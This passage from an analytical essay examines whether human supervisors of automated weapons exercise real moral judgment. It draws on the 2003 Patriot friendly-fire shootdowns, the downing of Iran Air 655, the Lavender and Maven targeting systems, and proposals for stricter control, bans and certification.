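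Their standard requires only that the operator be formally able to refuse, not that the operator deliberate, feel compassion or resist the machine's influence. They argue that someone who defers to software has still chosen to defer, and that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure. On this view, most decision-support systems leave human agency intact.

The freedom to refuse is therefore a weak defence of supervision as armed forces might practise it. Cigna's doctors were formally able to open a patient's file. An officer who approves 50 targets at once has the same kind of freedom, but it does very little for the people on the list. The possibility of mercy protects someone only if the officer sees that person and has time to react. Even if the freedom to refuse matters for its own sake, an armed force that values it should give officers the conditions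 in which they might use it.

Human freedom can also make attacks worse, because soldiers act out of anger, fear and revenge as well as pity. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the objection that anyone who counts the lives spared by compassion must also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill. They reply that their case rests on the value of choice itself rather than on kindness. They also accept that if a weapon greatly reduced suffering, that benefit could outweigh the value of choice. Neither side has figures for how often soldiers spare lawful targets, so nobody can yet say how large the reduction would have to be.

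### Judgment made before the attack

Commanders can settle many moral questions before launching a weapon, when they set its limits and decide whether to use it. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, so it makes its last judgment before firing, but few people would say that its attacks involve no moral judgment.

Deciding in advance works well for questions of value. In the surrender case, a commander can decide days ahead, with legal advice, how much worse it is to kill a surrendering man than to spare a fighter. The operator then needs only to estimate the chance that the man is surrendering, which is much easier to do in four seconds. Nobody can make that estimate in advance, because it depends on what the man does at the time, such as raising his arm.

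A commander could write a rule to abort an attack whenever someone raises both hands. If the sensors could detect the gesture, the rule would protect people who surrender in the standard way. It would miss a man with one arm up and a rifle in his other hand. Enemy fighters who learned of the rule could also raise their hands to stop an attack and then continue fighting. And no commander would have written a rule for the case George Orwell described from the Spanish Civil War, when he chose not to shoot a soldier who was running while holding up his trousers.

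A broader rule would stop the attack whenever anything unexpected happened. That is reasonable only when the attack can wait, and it requires a person or software to notice the unexpected event. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build weapons that imitate human restraint, which would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build them. Such weapons would still spare only the kinds of people their designers had thought of or their training data included.

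How much can change after the last human judgment depends on the delay and the place. Suppose that facts which should stop an attack, such as a family arriving, appear at random, once every m minutes on average. The chance that at least one appears within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718:

| Time from last judgment to strike | Quiet area: one change every 10 hours | Busy area: one change every 10 minutes |
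|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.1% | 6% |
| 6 hours | 45% | Almost certain |

These rates are invented, but the contrast between the rows would hold for most realistic rates. A commander who launches a 40-second strike in an empty desert has already judged nearly everything that matters. But one who sends a weapon to search a town for six hours has approved attacks in circumstances that do not yet exist, and somebody would have to judge each attack again when the weapon found a target.

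In the busy area, that second look would have to come no more than about six seconds before the strike to keep the chance of an unseen change below 1%. But the operator in the surrender case needed six seconds just to choose and act, and could no longer abort once impact was five seconds away.

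## How human supervision has worked in weapons already used

For decades, people have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, mostly in air defence. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that at least 89 armed forces have air-defence systems, and they catalogue 28 of these systems. They conclude that operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it as manufacturers automated more of the work.

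In automatic mode, several short-range systems in the catalogue can fire only about six seconds after detecting a target. Nobody can deliberate much in six seconds, so whoever switches on automatic mode has already made most of the moral judgment. Better equipment can sometimes help operators identify targets. The manufacturer of the Crotale system says its infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which they would otherwise have to guess.

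Bode and Watts also examine cases in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They chose cases that ended badly, so their study can't establish how often supervision fails. It is more useful for learning how it fails, because investigators reconstructed some of these shootdowns in great detail.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the American Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considers the mode a poor fit because Patriot covers lower, busier airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

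The U.S. Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war overconfident in the system, then reduced crews' training and experience. He warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

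On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

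The computer mislabelled the Tornado because its definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. Its programmers had based the definition on missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado didn't reply because its transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's crew also lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

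This was an error of commission, but the crew had little way to check the label. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

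After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later in the invasion, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

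The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Because of the precaution, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interception after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence for aborting looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. As with hospital warnings, a low error rate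 led to a large share of mistaken engagements because real threats were so rare.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because he thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports his concern about training. Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking other air traffic had faded.

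The F/A-18 shooting suggests that an extra human step helps only if the person knows what the machine will do next. Afterwards, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of action, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.

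The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the way armed forces buy and develop software also contributes to such accidents. One of its examples is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations identified problems with the navigation software. The Tornado shooting fits this argument because the overbroad definition was in the computer before the crew saw the label, and watching the screen more closely would not have revealed it.

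### Iran Air flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. In a review attached to the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do it.

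Aegis accurately recorded the aircraft's position, height and speed, along with its civilian transponder code. A person could have concluded from these that it was an airliner, but the system did not. A sailor had labelled it an F-14, an Iranian fighter, after briefly receiving a military code. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The sailor's equipment was still pointing at the airport because he had to move its search area by hand and had not done so.

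| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What the data showed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft has just taken off from Bandar Abbas | Start tracking it |
| 06:50 | 40 | Civilian code, and a military code that appears briefly | Report an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | Aircraft still approaching | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, with no sign of a fighter's radar | Captain holds fire |
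| 06:53 | 15 to 12 | Still climbing | One man reports that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 9 | Above 13,000 feet, inside a civilian air corridor | Captain fires |

About seven minutes passed between the aircraft's detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one to make the final decision. Throughout, his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled sharply during a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. It had also left 27 minutes late, so it did not match any scheduled departure.

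The man who falsely reported that the aircraft was descending had a screen that should have shown it climbing. He repeated the report at every opportunity, eventually shouting it. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed it on without checking the screen in front of him. The adviser later said he had been reacting to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what his adviser told him.

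Medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested that the man was so sure an F-14 was attacking that his mind rejected contrary evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

Bode and Watts put more of the blame on the machine. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have got accurate data about the American aircraft, which was descending. Stress could have made that mistake harder to notice, so both explanations may be partly right.

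Officials disagreed about whether the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been decisive. Crowe thought it had probably not settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But soon after the shooting, Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted him on both points.

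Crist's view seems more plausible. The captain had held fire at 20 miles because he saw no sign of a fighter's radar, and he still saw none when he fired at nine miles. The aircraft was closer, which gave him a reason to act, but the reported descent was the main new evidence that it was hostile.

The shooting is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no automated recommendation to reject. Some of them misread correct data or did not look at it, and the captain relied on their reports. A system that displayed "probably an airliner" might have prevented the attack, but the crew were so convinced they faced a fighter that they might have dismissed the message.

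People also make such mistakes without automated targeting. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, didn't know. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, uses the case to argue that human control does not guarantee good judgment.

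Three decades of better technology have not eliminated the problem at sea. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Unlike an air-defence crew, officers who review targets proposed by software often have no real deadline.

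Israel has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search data on suspected fighters and recommend targets. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that officers spent only seconds approving each target. The Israeli military denied the account. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that approvals took only seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before accepting a target.

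Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote and give no alternative figure for how long approvals took. The two accounts could also both be true, since commanders could accept low confidence while reviewers rushed, but they describe different failures. Officers who approved targets in seconds were probably rubber-stamping them. Even a careful officer who followed the rules could approve many mistakes if commanders set the required confidence too low.

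If commanders accept as a target anyone whom the software rates as at least 80% likely to be a fighter, and the ratings are accurate, about one in five people rated at 80% will not be fighters. An officer could study such a person's file for an hour, find nothing new and approve the strike under the rules. More time would help only if the officer had evidence that the software lacked, or permission to demand more certainty. The commanders made the main moral judgment when they chose the 80% cutoff, and they should answer for it.

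The United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly got information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

In earlier use of Maven, an Army corps with 20 people working on targets matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the two groups handled equal numbers of targets, each target received about 1% as much staff time. People may still have examined targets just as carefully, because much of the saved work may have been finding and transferring data. The figures measure speed and staffing. They don't establish how well people reviewed targets, how long commanders considered each strike on Iran,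 how often they refused one, or whether Maven contributed to any civilian deaths.

A slow review by many people can fail too. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The *Technology and Society* essay attributes the bombing to faulty maps and a review process that missed the error, although planners usually spend days or weeks on strikes against fixed targets. As with the Tornado, the people who released the weapon had little chance of noticing a mistake in the information others had given them.

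### Missing figures and attacks that someone stopped

There appear to be no public figures on how long officers take to approve recommendations from Lavender or Maven, or on how many they refuse. Information about older systems is also incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

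The largest gap in the published record concerns attacks that a supervisor rightly stopped. Such attacks leave no wreckage and seldom lead to an inquiry. If Patriot crews in 2003 recognised 20 false tracks and held their fire, and misjudged only the two that led to shootings, they caught 20 of 22 mistakes, or 91%. If those two were the only false tracks that could have led to a launch, they caught none. The published record is consistent with either figure.

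The best documented case of restraint occurred during the Iran Air shooting. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had the same radar data, and its captain did not fire. Bode and Watts cite an account in which he judged that the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". His decision shows that an officer could interpret the data correctly in the few minutes available.

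But the commander of the Sides was in an easier situation than the captain of the Vincennes. The airliner was heading for the Vincennes, and the Sides was not in the gun battle. The Sides also did not have Aegis, so he wasn't overruling an automated recommendation. His judgment did not save the passengers, because the captain of the Vincennes had tactical command of both ships, and specialists aboard the Sides recognised the airliner's civilian code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

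The captain of the Vincennes also showed restraint at first. His adviser asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he rightly refused because the evidence was incomplete. The refusal gave his crew about two more minutes to discover their mistake, but they continued to give him false information.

A third possible case has weaker evidence. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) repeats a reporter's story about a contractor who ran into a Patriot command post to tell the crew not to shoot. The story would be a good example of an expert stopping a machine's mistake, but it needs confirmation from an official record.

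Armed forces could collect much better evidence. In 1988, the Vincennes was already recording what its operators' consoles showed and which buttons they pressed, and investigators used these records to discover that the reported descent was false. Targeting software could record when each recommendation appeared, what evidence the officer opened, how long the review took and whether the officer rejected the recommendation. Armed forces could publish yearly totals without naming any targets. To find out how many rejections were correct, they would have to investigate a sample of the targets their officers rejected, as well as those they approved.

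## How far the evidence from driving and medicine applies to weapons

People who supervise weapons don't all work under the same conditions as drivers and clinicians, although the case against relying on supervisors assumes they do. A missile-defence crew waiting for an attack works under different conditions from an officer working through a list of targets. But each failure seen on roads and in hospitals has particular causes, so we can check which weapons share them.

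### Which weapons share the conditions

People's attention lapses when they watch a system for a long time and rarely need to act. They take over slowly when they haven't been following events, which is dangerous when there is little time to act. They dismiss warnings when most earlier ones were false and checking takes effort. They approve wrong recommendations when the software is usually right and disagreeing means extra work.

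| Failure | Missile-defence crew | Operator who can abort a loitering munition | Officer approving a target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed attention | Likely: watches are long and real missiles are rare | Likely on long flights: the weapon may search for hours before it finds anything | Less likely: every target needs a response, though a long shift is tiring |
| Slow takeover | Likely: the crew may have only seconds to understand a track | Possible: a dive lasts seconds, but the operator only has to abort it | Unlikely: the commander usually sets the deadline |
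| Dismissed warnings | Unlikely for missile alerts, since ignoring a real one could kill the crew; likelier for warnings that a target may be friendly | Depends on how many are false; aborting often costs little, so heeding them is easier | Likely if most warnings about civilians are false |
| Approval of wrong recommendations | Likely: the crew often can't check a label in time | Likely: the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing | Very likely: approving takes a click, while refusing may need a written reason |

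These judgments are about typical arrangements, many of which armed forces can change. Shorter watches would help a missile-defence crew, for example, and an officer with one target an hour could study each file.

The argument is only that a supervisor's presence doesn't ensure moral judgment. For any given weapon, one serious failure of the four is enough to support this, and each job in the table is exposed to at least one. But a driver's average takeover time or a radiologist's error rate can't predict how large these failures will be for a weapon crew.

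Many weapon operators have an easier job than drivers in one respect, because they can stop the machine more safely. The ICRC points out that interrupting a civilian machine can be more dangerous than letting it continue, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a car that halts on a busy highway may cause a crash. A loitering munition that breaks off its dive usually harms nobody, provided it has somewhere safe to go. Missile defence is the exception, since stopping an interceptor may let the missile through.

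### Evidence from military tasks

The evidence on attention needs the least adapting. Research on it began with wartime radar crews, and Mackworth tested military personnel.

There is also some direct evidence on how people handle computer recommendations. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) describes an experiment by Cummings that used an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When operators only had to approve the computer's recommendation, their accuracy fell significantly if the recommendation was wrong. The West Point cadets also followed some wrong advice, although less often than the public. Both studies were simulations, but their tasks were closer to targeting than reading a mammogram is.

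Measurements of how people take over from automation come mostly from drivers, and the military evidence consists of individual accidents. The evidence on warnings is the most indirect. The formula for false alarms applies to any detector of rare events, so a system that warns crews about civilians could easily produce mostly false warnings. The claim that crews would then dismiss them is inferred from how doctors and nurses behave.

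### What could make military supervisors better

Military operators, unlike the general public, go through selection and training. Kahn and colleagues give reasons to expect this to help. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and they know they may have to use these systems in combat. But Kahn and colleagues also give reasons to expect officers to do worse than civilians. Officers may delegate to software to keep up with a fast battle, rely on it because they know their own limits, or lack the technical knowledge to recognise when it is likely to fail.

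Knowing a system well doesn't necessarily keep people attentive. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016, in the weeks before its first fatal American crash. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and admitted that this was "not a recommended use". This is only an anecdote, but few drivers could have had better access to information about the car.

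Teams may offer more protection than training does. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) notes that planning a strike can involve hundreds of people over months. He objects to judging human control by looking only at the person who releases the weapon, which he compares to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital organises its work.

More reviewers help only if they check independently. If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if in half of the cases the second accepts the first's verdict without looking, together they will miss 12% (half of 20% plus half of 4%). On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser added no independent check because he passed on a false report without looking at his own screen.

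A whole organisation can make the same mistake even without a deadline. The British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Kahn and colleagues say that users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, preferring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were stealing. The system didn't use AI, and its users had far longer to decide than an air-defence crew has. But a targeting team whose members all rely on the same database could fail in the same way.

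Higher stakes might also make supervisors more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people were more cautious about trusting algorithms when decisions were more important. This caution would help an officer reject a bad target, but it could also lead a crew to reject a correct warning.

How fear of blame affects supervisors may depend on what happens if they do nothing. The West Point paper cites findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. To avoid the harsher blame, an officer who must approve each strike can refuse, while a supervisor with a veto can let the weapon continue. In another experiment, however, people blamed a drone pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it. Fear of blame could therefore push supervisors either way, and an armed force would have to test this with its own procedures and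 officers.

### What could make supervision harder in war

Unlike bad weather or a rare disease, an enemy tries to deceive the system and its crew. Suppose the system misidentifies one track in 1,000, and the crew catches every mistake except during the 10% of the time when it is distracted. If the mistakes and distractions are unrelated, the crew will miss a misidentification on one track in 10,000. But an enemy who could use decoys to distract the crew just as the system was misidentifying something could raise this rate toward one in 1,000. Civilian tests don't measure this danger, because no opponent is trying to make the person and the machine fail together.

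War also differs from the conditions in which developers train and test software. Schraagen cites Lindsay's argument that AI depends on large amounts of data and stable collective judgments, which war disrupts. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that machine-learning models can perform worse without warning in situations unlike their training data. A supervisor whose trust in a system comes from months of peacetime exercises may have little idea how it will behave in its first battle.

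ARI also argues that autonomy is most useful where supervision is weakest, such as in fast engagements and places with no communications. For a weapon with no communication link, this is true by definition, since nobody can send it a command to veto an attack. ARI's claim that automation bias is also strongest in these conditions is less well supported, because a countdown didn't make pathologists follow wrong advice more often.

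Fear is harder to study, because researchers can't put volunteers in real danger to see whether they misread a screen. The best evidence comes from accidents such as the Iran Air shootdown, where several pressures acted at once. Operating a weapon remotely removes the physical threat, but Cummings argues in her Technology and Society essay that remote operators still struggle to absorb all the relevant information quickly and without bias.

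Crews may also get less feedback on their mistakes than hospital staff, though a missile-defence crew may find wreckage to examine. This argument is strong, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

There is good evidence that armed forces are under pressure to act quickly. Kahn and colleagues report that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it. This clearly leaves less time for checking, but how far it worsens judgment is less certain.

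Automation can also erode the skills that a supervisor needs in an emergency. Schraagen cites Bainbridge's research on this "deskilling" and Endsley's research on the related problem that people become less able to take over as automation improves. An armed force could keep its crews in practice by making them do some of the work manually, but the automation would then save less labour.

### Stricter control or prohibition

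People who accept much the same evidence about supervision disagree about what should replace it. Sharkey uses Cummings' Tomahawk experiment to argue that people should have more control over each attack, but Cummings concludes that the most important human decisions should come before the attack.

Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. He distinguishes five levels of human control:

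| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person can deliberate properly |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
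| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

He rejects simple approval because it encourages automation bias. A brief chance to veto has the same problem and leaves less time for doubt. He adds that attacking unless somebody objects undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians, such as the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control include full awareness of the target area, active involvement, time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. They are so demanding that a fighter pilot firing beyond visual range might not meet them, and a human veto over missile defences would not meet them either.

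A more flexible version of this scheme makes the first two levels the default and lets governments agree on exceptions. A veto could be enough for defences that fire only at incoming shells and missiles. Approval could be enough for an attack in open sea or desert with no civilians nearby, or for a target planners had already chosen, if the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed. For most other attacks, a brief veto would remain unacceptable.

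The ICRC suggested a different safeguard in 2019, which was to design weapons that always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before attacking. This would directly address the problem of operators taking over too slowly, but a short-range defence with six seconds to act may not have time to wait for them.

Supporters of stricter control also have to assume that a person who chooses the target will judge better than one who approves or vetoes the software's choice. Accidents give some reason to doubt this. On the Vincennes, people identified the aircraft and decided to fire without any automated recommendation. Cummings cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the 1994 shooting of two American helicopters over Iraq. Evidence that supervisors fail does not show that people with more control would do better under the same pressure. To find out, researchers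 would need to give comparable crews the same engagements at different levels of control, then count both the wrongful attacks that went ahead and the lawful ones the crews stopped.

Another danger is that rules will assign people responsibility without giving them control. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog argues that leaving decisions to a controlling human could make that person formally, but not actually, responsible.

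Others would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee meaningful human control, according to Wood (2026), a philosopher who disagrees. The evidence on supervision justifies a general ban only if no limits on the target, place or duration would make such a weapon acceptable. Some supporters of a ban also believe it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, whatever its error rate.

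Wood replies that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out missile defences that few people object to. A narrower ban could still allow these defences. In 2021 the ICRC called for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable, while restricting the rest.

A ban on attacks without human involvement would still allow rubber-stamp approval. An officer who approves 50 software-generated targets at once is involved, so the ban would not cover that system. Supporters of a ban would therefore need a standard for deciding when a human decision was real.

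### Certification before use

Cummings proposes certifying a weapon before an attack instead of relying on someone to correct it during one. Senior decision-makers would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Developers and the armed forces would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. The weapon would also need safeguards against hacking.

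She thinks this already works for some fixed targets. A Tomahawk can travel over 1,000 miles and hit a building to within metres. It compares the scene with stored digital maps and doesn't use machine learning. She says it hits such targets much better than a pilot, who may be tired, overloaded or under fire. But only a small share of targets are fixed and well mapped. Certification also relies on people choosing the right target, and people once chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

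For moving or unexpected targets, a certifier has to assume that tests can predict how the weapon will perform in war. Cummings herself raised the most serious objection to this in 2019, when she wrote that engineers did not know how to predict when machine-learning vision would misidentify an object. In one set of examples, a system that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions had trouble recognising them at odd angles. Vehicles on a battlefield are often overturned or damaged. Software has improved since then, but in 2026 ARI still described unpredictable failures outside the training data as a serious risk.

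Even with a suitable test, certification could require many trials. If a weapon makes a serious mistake with probability p on each trial, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent trials without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester therefore needs enough error-free trials to satisfy:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one mistake. Simulators make that many trials feasible, but the value of the results depends on how closely the simulation matches real war. If the enemy invents a new decoy or the developer changes the software, testers may have to repeat some of the trials.

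Like planted errors, these tests need agreed correct answers, but there is often no agreed answer to whether civilian deaths would be excessive. A certificate could show that a weapon identifies vehicles more accurately than soldiers do without showing that it makes better decisions about proportionality.

Cummings also wants to end American weapon manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Liability would give them more reason to test thoroughly, but it might also lead them to insist on a human supervisor who could take the blame. Any change in the law would have to prevent that.

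### More autonomy or better supervisors

Cummings argues that armed forces would be obliged to use an autonomous weapon if it proved better than people in changing conditions. If a human supervisor adds little, keeping one may only slow the weapon down or introduce new mistakes.

That conclusion requires comparing the weapon alone with the weapon under a supervisor. Showing that the weapon outperforms a person working alone isn't enough, because the two may make different mistakes. The ICRC notes that image-recognition systems make errors no human would make. A supervisor who was worse than the software overall could still notice that it had labelled a school bus as a tank. The comparison would also have to count the lawful attacks a supervisor stopped by mistake and the harm caused by waiting for approval.

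Wood's case for autonomy doesn't require the weapon to outperform people. He defends some "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch, if the user controls them in advance. For example, the user of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers could send it only to places without heavy machinery, limit its range, and program it to switch itself off after an hour.

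Wood compares an autonomous anti-tank weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets the thermostat too low for a visitor with a medical condition has made a careless choice, but still controls the temperature. Wood calls systems that carry out their users' intentions "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading". A commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to a construction site likewise has control and is responsible for using it badly.

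This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility disappears whenever nobody supervises an attack, but being able to blame the commander doesn't protect the bulldozer driver. Wood's argument also assumes that users act in good faith and know both the weapon's weaknesses and the area. He suggests attacking at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines, but at harvest time they often work after dark. Such surprises are hard to rule out during a long search, though they are less likely if the weapon flies only briefly over a small, closely watched area.

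Other researchers would keep human supervision and improve it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is how people use and over-rely on military AI, rather than autonomy itself. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, warns that armed forces could repeat deadly private-sector errors unless training and design account for human trust.

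In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces, and regular reviews of the rules for using a system. Drivers can receive new automated features through a software update without taking a test, but an armed force could bar operators from using an updated weapon until they show that they understand the changes. Kahn and colleagues warn, however, that automation bias affects even highly trained airline pilots when an interface is poor, and that accidents can still happen in organisations that work to prevent that bias.

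Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point results suggest training could reduce automation bias. For training to be an adequate policy, its benefits would have to last and hold up under combat stress, and the cadet experiment tested neither. Training also can't replace adequate time and information, which commanders and designers would have to provide.
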